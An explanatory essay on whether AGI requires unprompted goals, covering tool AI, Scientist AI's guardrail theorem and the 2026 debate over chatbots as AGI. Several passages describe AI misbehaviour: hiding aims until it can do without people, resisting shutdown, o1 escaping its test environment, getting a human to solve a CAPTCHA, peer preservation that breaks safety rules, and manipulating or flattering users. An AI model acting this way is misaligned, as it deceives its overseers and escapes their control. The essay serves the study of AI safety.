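Most respondents to a survey of the AI research community put AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of a race to AGI, according to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published the survey in March 2025 as part of a report on the future of the field. A panel of 24 researchers wrote the report and conducted the survey (AIhub, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67 percent worked mainly in universities, 19 percent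 were in corporate research and about 20 percent were students (AAAI, 2025). According to The Decoder, 53 percent were in North America.

This is evidence about academic opinion more than about the companies, since only about 90 respondents worked in corporate research. The two options also overlap. OpenAI or Microsoft could say that it is pursuing very advanced AI while keeping the risks acceptable, so respondents who preferred the first option don't necessarily oppose building AGI.

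Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object to the goal itself. They describe six traps that can lead researchers to choose bad goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse:

- **Illusion of consensus.** People use the same word and assume that they want the same thing.
- **Supercharging bad science.** A vague goal makes it hard to say what an experiment tests or what result would count against it.
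- **Presuming value-neutrality.** A definition looks purely technical but contains a view of which abilities matter. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is one of their examples.
- **Goal lottery.** Money, fashion or luck decides what researchers pursue, as when they chase top scores on a popular test.
- **Generality debt.** Developers promise that a system will do everything, and so put off deciding what it is for. Nobody can then test it under its normal working conditions, because it has none.
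- **Normalised exclusion.** The people whom AI will affect, and experts in other subjects, have little say. The enormous cost of computing power leaves the decisions to a few companies.

The four companies illustrate the first trap. Meta and Microsoft both say "superintelligence", but Meta means AI that helps each person pursue their chosen aims, while Microsoft mostly means expert systems for particular fields. Other traps are less specific to AGI, since researchers chased test scores before the term "AGI" was popular and narrow AI can also need expensive computers.

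Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that the field pursue many specific goals at once and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them. If the field must have a single goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. But people disagree about what benefits them at least as much as they disagree about intelligence, so this goal would need just as much defining. Suleyman's essay describes humanist superintelligence in much the same terms, which shows how easily a company can adopt such a goal.

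They can't rule out that a better definition of AGI, such as DeepMind's levels, could avoid the traps. But they think people like AGI as a goal because it offers one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many specific aims. They also expect the word to attract hype however carefully anyone defines it.

A better reply is that general systems may achieve what narrow ones cannot. Suppose a hospital wants to know why so many patients return within a month. One program could analyse their medical records and another their prescriptions, but the cause might be a change to the bus timetable that made patients miss their check-ups. Nobody would have built a tool to look for that, but a system with broad knowledge might identify that possibility. Building one general system may also cost less than building many narrow ones, an argument Liang appears to accept. In the leaked transcript he wants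 to put everything into a general-purpose agent and give agents for finance or medicine lower priority, and ChinaTalk reports his view that products will be trivial to make once general intelligence exists. Language models give this argument some support, because a single model can now translate, write programs and discuss the law, which used to take separate systems.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could accept much of this. A laboratory can aim to reduce repeat admissions, and use the most general model available, without making generality its goal. Narrow systems have also had great successes, such as AlphaFold, the protein-structure program that DeepMind rates as superhuman in its levels of AGI. Liang wants to build general intelligence first and specialise later, while Suleyman prefers to begin with particular fields. Testing whether a general model with no special preparation could diagnose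 patients as well as MAI-DxO does would help to decide between these approaches. If it could, Microsoft would have gained little by specialising. If specialised systems kept their lead in many fields, people could have many of the benefits that Liang expects from AGI without needing to control a system that can do everything.

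## Tool AI and Scientist AI, proposals for an AGI that only answers

Suleyman hopes to keep very capable AI under control mainly by making each system narrow. Other researchers would keep the system general but stop it from acting. Such a system, usually called tool AI, answers or advises and leaves every action to people. It could count as AGI for DeepMind, but not under OpenAI's Charter.

### A map that doesn't drive

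Holden Karnofsky proposed the idea in 2012, when he helped to run GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities. People kept asking GiveWell about the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on making AGI safe. As Karnofsky understood it, the institute expected an AGI to maximise a utility function, a formula that gives every possible outcome a score, and to be powerful enough to reshape the world to raise that score. The outcome would then depend on choosing the right formula. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) wrote that building such an AGI was far too dangerous to try. He put the chance of disaster above 90 percent, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument for the formula.

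He preferred to build AGI like Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as programs that differ only in their last step:

1. Both calculate which action would do best on some measure, using a fixed set of data.
2. The tool then explains the calculation to the user, with the likely results and the alternatives. The agent carries the action out.

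If programmers can separate these steps, they can write the explanation step and leave out the execution step. Karnofsky thought nearly all modern software allowed this, so he expected AGI to allow it too. *Tools versus agents*, an early response, describes an AI that has to prevent human suffering and finds two plans: kill everybody, or cure all diseases and make everybody young. An agent would start killing people if it gave that plan the higher score, whereas a tool would list both plans and let a person choose.

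Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, answered for the institute that the proposal sounded simple only because it was stated in English. Karnofsky hadn't explained how the program would understand what the user wanted, predict the consequences of an action, find a good plan without checking every possible one, or make the plan clear to the user. Explaining the plan could itself be very hard, and users would have to take some answers on trust. If the chess computer Deep Blue advised moving a pawn, its full reason would be a tree of billions of possible move sequences. A medical tool might give the DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no human expert could confirm that the protein would fold as predicted.

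Requiring explanations that people understand and believe creates another problem, because the program then has to choose its words by their effect on the reader. In an example Yudkowsky borrows from a commenter, a patient asks the tool for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. It answers that he will die soon whatever he does, and he kills himself in despair. The prediction was accurate, and his death got rid of the disease at no cost.

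A tool can steer the patient this way only if it scores its answers by what people do after reading them. A program that always printed its best plan in a fixed format couldn't do so, though the patient might not understand the printout. Karnofsky's distinction therefore works when the last step only displays the plan, and becomes less reassuring as developers try to improve the explanation based on its results.

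Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* compares four AI designs. An oracle answers questions, and a tool is software that isn't designed to pursue goals. A genie carries out a command and then waits for another. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to pursue some broad aim. A genie would take steps without being prompted for each one, and a sovereign would also start new tasks unprompted. But neither would need to form its own goals, because people could supply the command or the mandate.

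Karnofsky distinguished tools from oracles, which most writers pictured as agents locked in a box. The usual worries about oracles assume an agent. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists several from Bostrom's book, including that an oracle might manipulate people into asking easy questions, or change the world to make it easier to predict. An oracle would have no reason to do either unless it had an aim, such as being right as often as possible.

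### Why a tool might not stay one

In an essay first published in 2016, the independent writer Gwern expects agents to drive tools out of the market, because the time people spend on supervision limits how much work AI can do. If a human supervisor causes half the delay in a share-trading system, speeding up the software can never make the system more than twice as fast, which would be a crippling disadvantage against rivals with no supervisor.

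People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves the computer suggested. Gwern writes that by about 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, decided more and more games.

Karnofsky had expected most software to advise people, because so much of it already did. Yudkowsky replied that people notice only the software that interacts with them. Computers move data around in memory, cars adjust their fuel mixture, and factory robots move their arms, all without first suggesting the action to a person. Programmers leave people out wherever asking them is more trouble than their advice is worth.

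This is a strong argument that companies will build agents, as they have. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow them down, but he thinks the pressure to build agents will always be there. Commercial pressure explains only some of what "without prompts" can mean. A trading firm gains from software that buys shares without asking, and may gain from software that looks for new markets on its own, but it gains nothing from software with an aim that conflicts with making the firm money.

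Gwern gives even more weight to learning. A system can learn faster if it chooses what to study and how long to spend on each problem. Suppose a laboratory wants to know at which of 1,000 temperature settings a material melts. A system that tests the middle setting, and then the middle of the remaining range each time, needs 10 tests, since $2^{10}=1{,}024$. A system that must accept random settings would usually need hundreds. For the same reason, a medical trial that adapts as results come in can often finish with a fraction of the usual number of patients. Gwern adds a short proof that agents are at least as capable as tools, because an agent can always choose to only answer.

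The proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and Gwern admits that it assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. He also uses "action" so broadly that it includes attention, the part of a neural network that gives some words in the input more weight than others. But attention is part of the fixed calculation inside a language model, and it doesn't make the model less dependent on a prompt. Choosing an experiment is more like acting, but a tool can recommend an experiment for a laboratory to run. Karnofsky suggested a similar arrangement for collecting data.

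Language models are also a partial counterexample. They acquired much of their general ability by learning to predict a fixed collection of text that people had assembled. They can discuss almost anything, yet they do nothing between questions. Developers now add a good deal of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions, so Gwern may still be right about what the highest levels of ability require.

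Even a system that only answers can change a great deal, because people act on its answers. Gwern's example is the effect of map software on traffic. Suppose 4,000 drivers have two routes to the same town. Each route has a narrow road that takes one minute for every 100 cars on it, and a wide road that always takes 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly, so everyone's trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Then the map shows a very short lane that joins the two narrow roads. Any one driver saves time by using it, so eventually they all do, and everyone's trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes, an effect known as Braess's paradox.

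Nobody wanted the traffic jam, and nothing in the software was designed to cause it. The example shows that advice can do harm on a large scale, especially once people follow it without thinking. But every driver had asked for directions, so it isn't evidence that a tool would act without being asked.

A short post called *Tools want to become agents* describes how advice could lead to more autonomy. The best plan for reaching a goal makes good use of everything available, including the AI itself. If a hotel asks how to cut its heating bill, the best answer may be to let the AI control the boilers. The hotel can refuse and pay more for heating, but every hotel that accepts has turned its tool into an agent. A person still decides whether to make that change, and does so for a purpose they chose.

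### Where an unprompted goal would come from

Stephen Omohundro and Bostrom both argued that almost any final goal would lead a capable system to pursue certain other aims, an idea now called instrumental convergence. An AI trying to prove a theorem, cure a disease or sell shoes will do better with more computers, more knowledge and no interruptions, so it has a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

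In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain why this could be so dangerous. While people remained stronger than such a system, it would do best to hide its aims and cooperate. It would have a reason to keep a bargain with people only until it could manage without them. Bengio and colleagues compare such a bargain to peace between two nuclear powers, which lasts because neither can safely destroy the other.

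But the argument begins with a final goal, so it can't explain where that goal came from. If a mathematician asks an agent to prove a theorem and it rents extra computers without telling her, it has taken an unprompted and possibly very harmful step, but towards an aim she supplied. Karnofsky made a related complaint that Omohundro's work seemed to assume an AGI would be an agent.

Without the theorem to prove, the agent would have no reason to rent computers. As with the inbox assistant, that reason comes from the assigned task rather than from a goal of the agent's own. Anyone who expects an AGI to have unprompted goals needs a second argument that explains how a system could acquire one.

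Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that training an AI to succeed will teach it to want things, in the practical sense that it will keep pushing towards a result and look for a way round every obstacle. This behaviour helps with hard problems in any subject, so training on many of them strengthens it in general. Developers check whether the system succeeded, not what it was pushing towards, and a system can succeed while pushing towards something they didn't intend. Evolution favoured people who ate energy-rich food, for example, and left them with a taste for sweetness that they now satisfy with artificial sweeteners. An AI might likewise end up pursuing something that merely accompanied success in training.

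Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book, write that AIs "tend to get more driven" as training makes them more effective. They cite OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and another OpenAI model that thought of a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. Both models showed initiative by taking steps that nobody had prompted. But they were working on tasks that people had set, so the examples don't show that the drive would outlast the task. Giving a model no task at all would be a better test.

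Amodei argues that a model may also imitate motives it finds in human writing. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests this as an explanation for peer preservation, in which an AI breaks safety rules to protect another AI. Protecting another system often does nothing for the user's task and may put the protecting AI at risk, so it is harder to explain as a means to an assigned goal. It could still be a habit that appears only in situations resembling the stories it came from, rather than a lasting aim.

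### Taking one ingredient away

If danger requires several properties at once, developers could leave one out. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objects to the assumption that advanced AI must resemble a single mind with a utility function. He expects general ability to come from a large collection of services, each with a limited job. One might translate documents, another might design computer chips, and others might develop new services as people needed them. Together they could do everything people expect of an AGI, though no single service would have a general aim. The collection would fit the description of AGI in OpenAI's Charter, which uses the plural "systems", except for the requirement to be highly autonomous.

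Single language models now do many of the jobs that Drexler might have given to separate services, which counts against his account of how general ability would develop. This matters less for safety, because a company can use one model for thousands of small, separate tasks and end each when it is done. A harder problem arises if another program assigns the tasks and decides which are worth doing, because the system as a whole then starts its own work even though each service waits for instructions.

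In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, takes AGI to mean "autonomous general intelligence". He sees the danger in combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and wants people to build tools that lack at least one of the three. For example, AlphaFold is superhuman but narrow, and a self-driving car acts independently but only drives. By Aguirre's definition, an AGI that only answers is a contradiction in terms, but this part of the disagreement is about what "AGI" means.

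In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face argue that the risk to people grows as users hand over more control. They oppose developing systems that can write and run their own code without limits set by people. Their argument doesn't depend on agents having bad aims, because an agent that misunderstands a request will do more damage if it can work for a week before anyone checks on it. Like the restrictions that Microsoft promises, their proposal allows a good deal of partial autonomy, so it would not confine AI to answering questions.

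### How Scientist AI would answer a question

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped found modern deep learning, has the most detailed plan for a system that is general and highly intelligent but not an agent. He calls it Scientist AI and is developing it at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal. In a 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, affordances (what a system can do in the world) and goal-directedness. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have very few affordances and no preference among outcomes.

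It has two main parts. A world model forms theories about what causes what, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. The answers are probabilities:

$$P(Y \mid X, D)=\sum_{T} P(T \mid D)\,P(Y \mid X,T)$$

Here $Y$ is the possible answer, $X$ is the situation in the question, $D$ is the data and $T$ is a theory. The system works out how likely $Y$ is under each theory and averages the results, giving more weight to the theories that the data support.

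Suppose fish are dying in a lake, and the system has two theories. Either fertiliser from a farm is removing oxygen from the water, or the fish have a virus. A test then finds low oxygen. A user asks whether the fish will recover if the farm stops using fertiliser. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Theory | Probability before the test | Chance of low oxygen if true | Probability after the test | Chance of recovery if true |
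|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fertiliser | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Virus | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

To get the probabilities after the test, the system multiplies the first two numbers in each row, which gives 0.30 and 0.10, and rescales the results to 0.75 and 0.25 so that they add up to one. Its answer is then 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.10, or about 63 percent. This answer includes both theories, not just the fertiliser theory, so a user who needs to be 90 percent sure knows to do another test. With millions of possible theories, nobody could calculate the sum exactly, so the inference machine is a neural network that approximates it.

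Most of the training data is text written by people, which may be false. A language model learns to write what a person would write next. Scientist AI is supposed to treat each text as an event to be explained, so that it can learn from dishonest text without learning to lie. If a company writes that its pesticide is safe, the system takes as fact only that the company wrote this. The pesticide may be safe, or the company may want to sell it, and the system has to estimate how likely each explanation is.

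Bengio and colleagues consider how the system might still acquire goals. If they rewarded it for being right over the long term, it could score better by making the world more predictable. It might also be able to choose between predictions that would each come true if people heard them, as when an election forecast affects how people vote. They therefore train it on fixed data, with no reward for anything that happens in the world. Users can also ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer. The system keeps no memory between questions, so it has nowhere to store a plan.

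A theory could in principle explain the data and still contain a hidden agenda. Like Legg and Hutter's formula, the design favours simplicity, and each extra bit needed to describe a theory halves its starting probability. Ten bits of hidden instructions would make a theory 1,024 times less likely at the start, and a complicated agenda would need far more than ten. Bengio and colleagues therefore think hidden agendas are unlikely, but want more research on them.

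They also use the system's uncertainty to answer Gwern's point about learning. A separate program would suggest the experiments expected to best distinguish between theories, and people would carry them out. In the lake example, it might suggest testing the fish for the virus. Researchers would get much of the benefit of choosing their data without using an agent, although they would have to wait for a person to do each experiment.

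### The safety case of 2026

Goldman (2026) reported that by January 2026 Bengio was more hopeful about AI safety "by a big margin" because of this research. In April he told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, that building honesty into AI would also make it safe. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) then set out a mathematical argument for this claim.

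They call the part that estimates probabilities the Predictor, and require its training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that nothing in the training may favour one Predictor over another because of what happened after people used its answers. Training a chatbot on users' approval breaks this rule, because flattery changes how users feel and so earns a better score. Developers also may not choose between finished versions by how well their answers worked out. Later events can become data for a future Predictor, so today's answers may still affect what it learns, but the current Predictor gets no reward for that.

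Before the surrounding software releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm with and without the answer. It compares the two estimates using log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of harm. If an answer would raise the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the log-odds would rise by about 2.3, and a guardrail that allows a rise of at most 1 would withhold it. This assumes that withholding an answer is safer, which might not be true in a medical emergency. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need separate analysis.

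The guardrail fails if the Predictor itself gives falsely low estimates of harm. The central theorem puts a limit on the chance of ending up with such a Predictor:

$$P(\text{training gives a dangerous Predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

- A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering.
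- $R_{\text{shell}}$ describes random Predictors before training. Bengio and colleagues group them by how far their answers are from the ideal ones, and $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group.
- $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply this share within a group.

If at most one in a billion random Predictors in each group is dangerous, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million. This is because the overall chance is an average of the chances in each group, and an average can't be larger than the largest number in it.

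The hard part is showing that the two numbers are small. For $R_{\text{shell}}$, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that could gradually damage 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 risky replies to each. If one Predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$.

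They use this figure only to give a sense of scale. The theorem doesn't assume that the errors are independent, and they might well be connected. A Predictor that underestimated any harm that built up slowly could approve all 10,000 replies because of that one fault, which would be far more likely than 10,000 independent errors.

The argument for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ is that training needs a signal to find something rare. A random neural network almost never translates French, but training can produce one that does by rewarding each small improvement in translation. Nothing in the Predictor's training rewards progress towards harm. Training might favour dangerous Predictors by accident, however, if whatever makes them dangerous also helps them predict. Bengio and colleagues allow for this possibility and call the condition an assumption.

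Nobody can calculate either number directly. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many Predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar accuracy. The search could refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare by finding many of them, but it couldn't prove the claim. Their paper also gives requirements for separating facts from things people have merely said, but no finished algorithm for doing so.

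LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes its result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The result addresses whether a Predictor would develop hidden goals, not deliberate misuse or isolated honest mistakes.

### Putting the predictor in a loop

A system that only answers is easy to turn into one that acts. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues described how to do this with the kind of loop that turns a language model into an agent. Someone writes a program that repeatedly asks Scientist AI what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, and carries out the answers. A trigger could start the program with nobody present.

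The finished agent could therefore start tasks and take steps within them without being prompted, even if the Predictor had no preferences. Its goal would come from whoever wrote the program. Bengio and colleagues consider this a misuse of the system and think preventing it will require security and laws as well as technical safeguards. A safe Predictor would at least make the goal's source easier to identify, because someone would have had to write the goal down.

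Bengio now wants to build agents in this way himself. According to Wiblin (2026), who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, he believes the same honest Predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The design puts any necessary initiative into separate code that people can inspect, and the guardrail checks each proposed action. In an example from *AI Safety*, this code might propose installing a software patch, and the Predictor would first forecast the consequences. But the theorem applies only to the Predictor, and a series of actions could be dangerous even if each one passed the guardrail. LawZero describes agents as a subject of current research.

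With this change, LawZero partly concedes Gwern's argument about the market. If customers wanted only answers, LawZero would have less reason to extend the design to agents. Bengio and colleagues had already written in their 2025 paper that competition between companies and between countries was selecting for more autonomous systems. They thought only worldwide coordination could stop this, and hoped governments would find it easier to agree on limits if a safer system offered many of the same benefits.

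The guardrail could also be useful without such an agreement, because a company could use it to check agents built in the ordinary way. Bengio and colleagues say the AI doing the checking must be at least as capable as the one it checks, so LawZero couldn't use a small, cheap model to check agents from the largest companies. Wiblin reports that critics think Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because frontier AI is advancing so quickly and costs so much to match.

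In July 2026 the chip company Nvidia donated computing resources to the project. LawZero (2026) said such equipment would be essential for training and evaluating the system's core components at scale. The theorem suggests what to look for in those tests, but it can't show whether a Predictor trained this way could recognise a dangerous plan from a leading agent.

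## The 2026 claim that chatbots which wait for prompts are already AGI

Bengio's group is still working on a general system that only answers questions. Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego (2026) think ordinary chatbots are already general enough to count as AGI. They make this case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment that *Nature* invited. They admit that chatbots wait for someone to ask and don't set their own goals, but argue that neither fact counts against calling chatbots AGI.

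### The standard and the evidence

The four work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Such a system needs breadth (ability in several fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in each). They give no exact threshold, because they think any would be arbitrary, and judge by clear cases such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which lack it however fast they multiply.

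According to Johnson, who described the comment for the university, they think a machine need not be perfect, master every field, work as a brain does or surpass people. Their reason is that no individual person is perfect or masters everything. They object that industry leaders often ask for perfect reliability or revolutionary discoveries, which most people could not deliver either.

They sort the evidence into three tiers:

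- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal results in olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They argue that the leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that the third can't be necessary for AGI because so few people reach it. On the first tier, Johnson mentions a Turing test at the same university in March 2025, in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time, much more often than they took the actual people for human.

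The argument from this evidence to intelligence is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best explains the facts. People conclude that a colleague understands algebra without looking inside her head. She might have memorised one proof, but memorisation becomes a worse explanation with every new kind of problem she solves. Chen and colleagues want people to judge machines the same way, and say that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

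The inference is weaker if the models have already seen similar problems. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, argue that developers increasingly train models on the tests themselves or on very similar material. High scores may then reflect preparation, and they cite medical studies in which models became unstable after minor changes to the material. This is a credible alternative explanation for the test results. Their economic evidence is weaker, because the studies they cite to show that AI can do little of a typical job date from 2023, well before the models in dispute.

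### The Oracle of Delphi

Chen and colleagues discuss goals in a few sentences, which a reader quotes in a reply to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy site Daily Nous. They accept that current models "do not form independent goals or initiate action unprompted", and that even coding agents typically act only when a user triggers a task, but they argue that "intelligence does not require autonomy". They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers only when consulted.

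They add that people have both intelligence and autonomy, which makes the two easy to confuse, and that autonomy matters for moral responsibility but is not part of intelligence. Johnson reports that they see AI's growing autonomy as an urgent reason for responsible design and shared governance, but not as a gain in intelligence. DeepMind's separate scales for ability and autonomy imply much the same. If this is right, a chatbot that waits for questions could still be AGI.

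But the oracle is more capable than the argument requires. If it answers every question accurately, it can answer "What should our city be worrying about?" or "Which of these problems deserves ten years of my life?" It would then be extremely good at choosing goals, even though it never acted on any of them. "Initiative" covers both the ability to choose good goals when asked and the disposition to begin unasked, and the oracle lacks only the disposition. Whether chatbots have the ability is a factual question that an imaginary oracle can't settle.

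Suppose a biologist has a brain injury and no longer starts anything on her own. When a colleague asks which experiment the laboratory should do next, she still chooses as well as ever and gives good reasons. Another biologist starts a new project every week, and nearly all of them are pointless. Most people would say that she has lost her drive and that he lacks judgement, and judgement sounds more like a part of intelligence than drive does. Even an alarm clock starts without being asked, so doing so doesn't require intelligence. Chen and colleagues therefore seem right that general intelligence doesn't require a disposition to act unprompted, but they have not shown that a system could lack the ability to choose what is worth doing and still be generally intelligent.

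A reader's argument in *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, supports the claim better than the oracle does. The reader suggests that intelligent action shows skill, and that skill involves doing one thing in order to achieve another. An agent that checks a calendar in order to decline the right meeting may meet this condition, no matter who wanted the meeting declined. On this view, acting intelligently means fitting means to ends, and the ends can come from someone else.

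### Critics whom initiative would not satisfy

Some of the best-known objections to the comment concern its definition of intelligence rather than prompts. The philosopher Feser (2026) argues in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* that the definition is circular. If a "cognitive" task is one that requires intelligence, Chen and colleagues have defined intelligence in terms of itself. He also finds the definition too broad, because a mere imitation of intelligence could meet it, just as pyrite would count as gold if gold were defined as any yellow metal.

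Feser thinks computers can only imitate intelligence, because they respond to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning. He therefore rejects the inference to the best explanation. He thinks people who know how computers work should not treat machine intelligence as one hypothesis among others, just as someone who knows how conjurors work does not treat real magic that way.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) writes that people infer intelligence in one another because they have no other explanation for what they observe. Vannacci argues that they do have another explanation for what language models do, since engineers built the models to predict tokens. Vannacci would consider a machine generally intelligent only if its known mechanism could not fully explain its behaviour.

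No language model could pass that test, because all its output comes from predicting tokens, including any answer that would impress Vannacci. Knowing in outline how a model works also doesn't explain why it can solve a particular olympiad problem. Bergen, who wrote the comment with three others, says of such systems that "we do not understand why we were successful".

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, replying on Daily Nous, imagines an enormous look-up table with a suitable response to anything a person might type. Its output would be as good as a person's, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. He concludes that how a system produces its answers is relevant evidence, and that knowing someone is human is a legitimate reason to conclude something about her that one wouldn't conclude about a computer. This is a serious objection to judging by behaviour alone, but it doesn't establish how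 closely language models resemble such a table, which only evidence about their internal workings could show.

All three critics' objections would still apply to a chatbot that started working without a prompt. A conjuror who starts a trick unasked is still a conjuror. Maudlin's table could include an entry for every minute in which nobody typed anything, with an action next to it. Feser holds that intelligence is essentially the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another, none of which requires acting unprompted. Their arguments therefore don't support the claim that intelligence requires the ability to choose goals or a disposition to act without being asked.

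### An intelligence that someone has to ask

A better objection to the comment uses its own definition of general intelligence, which is the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that people do. Deciding what to work on seems to be one of those tasks, and possibly the most important. People spend much of their working lives doing it. A scientist picks a question, an editor picks a story, and an engineer decides which of forty complaints points to a real fault. By early 2026, models had solved some of the open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, but those problems were already on a list. Quattrociocchi and colleagues point out that some of them had stayed unsolved because they were obscure, not because they were deep. Telling obscure problems from deep ones takes mathematical judgement.

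A system that waits for questions also seems limited by what people think to ask. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that what matters is the prompt and how people interpret the output, rather than the vast number of combinations inside a model. He calls the human "the first and last node in the network".

Suppose a man with a headache asks a chatbot which painkiller is best, and it correctly names one. A good doctor would also ask whether anyone else in the house has a headache, because a faulty boiler may be leaking carbon monoxide. A chatbot can also raise this in its answer without being asked to. An agent can go further, because it can take in web pages and test results that its user has never seen. Salvaggio's claim is therefore too strong for a system that can look things up. But if the man blames his headache on tiredness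 and asks nobody, the chatbot can't help him, whereas a visiting sister might notice that the whole family looks ill.

That limits how useful the chatbot is, but it less clearly limits its intelligence. A doctor asleep across town can't help him either, but is no less intelligent for being asleep. People can also reduce the limit easily. The man could ask "What should I be asking about my health?", and a trigger could send the system the same question every morning, along with readings from the sensors in his house. A timer and a standing instruction are enough to make the system start useful tasks if it is good at picking out what matters. Otherwise, it will start pointless ones every day. The limit is mainly a reason to build systems that start tasks unasked. It also supports counting the ability to choose tasks as part of intelligence, but not the disposition to start them.

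Will Conner, the reader who quoted the passage about Delphi, proposes that a generally intelligent system must be able to carry knowledge from one field to another, form new goals in response to new situations, and adapt as it pursues them. He thinks these requirements would rule out language models in principle. He also points out a gap in the comment's reply. Something can be necessary for intelligence without being part of it, as a heartbeat is necessary for human thought.

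Conner's condition is about an ability, though, which a tester could check by describing an unfamiliar situation and asking the system what it would try to achieve. A model that answered well would have formed a new goal, even if it then did nothing until the next message. So waiting for prompts doesn't rule chatbots out in principle.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that current models lack persistent goals and depend heavily on people to formulate their tasks. They don't separate what a model can't do from what nobody has set it up to do. A harness can store a goal for months, so models may lack persistent goals because of how people run them. But a model that formulates tasks badly even when asked to lacks an ability. They also count "autonomous goal-directed behavior" among the original standards for AGI. That fits Goertzel and Pennachin's book, but Gubrud described a war machine that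 waited for orders, and Legg and Hutter, whom they cite, measured how well an agent pursues goals that its environment sets.

The clearest case of a scale on which AGI acts without being asked is in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, a guide to AI accidents by Williams and Yampolskiy (2021). They reserve the top level for systems that act on intrinsic motivation, and give humans and AGI as examples. Intrinsic motivation means doing something because the activity itself is the reward, as when a child takes a radio apart to see what is inside. The top level describes a disposition, but they wrote the guide to help people assess risk, and a system that acts on its own motives is riskier whether or not it is more intelligent. The scale shows what they expected an AGI to be like. It doesn't give a reason to deny that a system with every mental ability and no such motives is AGI.

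A system can also have intrinsic motivation without having a goal of its own. Williams and Yampolskiy describe programs that explore video games efficiently because their designers reward them for finding anything new. Such a program learns to avoid dying because going back to the start is "boring". It explores without instructions, but its designers gave it the aim of seeking novelty, so that aim doesn't count as an unprompted goal.

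*A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats generating and refining goals as a key aspect of autonomy. According to this survey, current methods mostly discover subgoals, or smaller aims within a larger one, and lack the "intrinsic drives" needed for open-ended exploration and self-directed learning. The limit to subgoals is a gap in ability and the lack of drives is a gap in disposition, but the two may be connected. Someone who had never pursued a question of their own would probably be bad at judging which questions lead anywhere. Language models can learn something about making that judgment from records of other people's choices, but Gwern's argument that systems learn faster when they choose what to study applies here too. The disposition could therefore help produce intelligence without being part of it.

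### Ten abilities, none of them initiative

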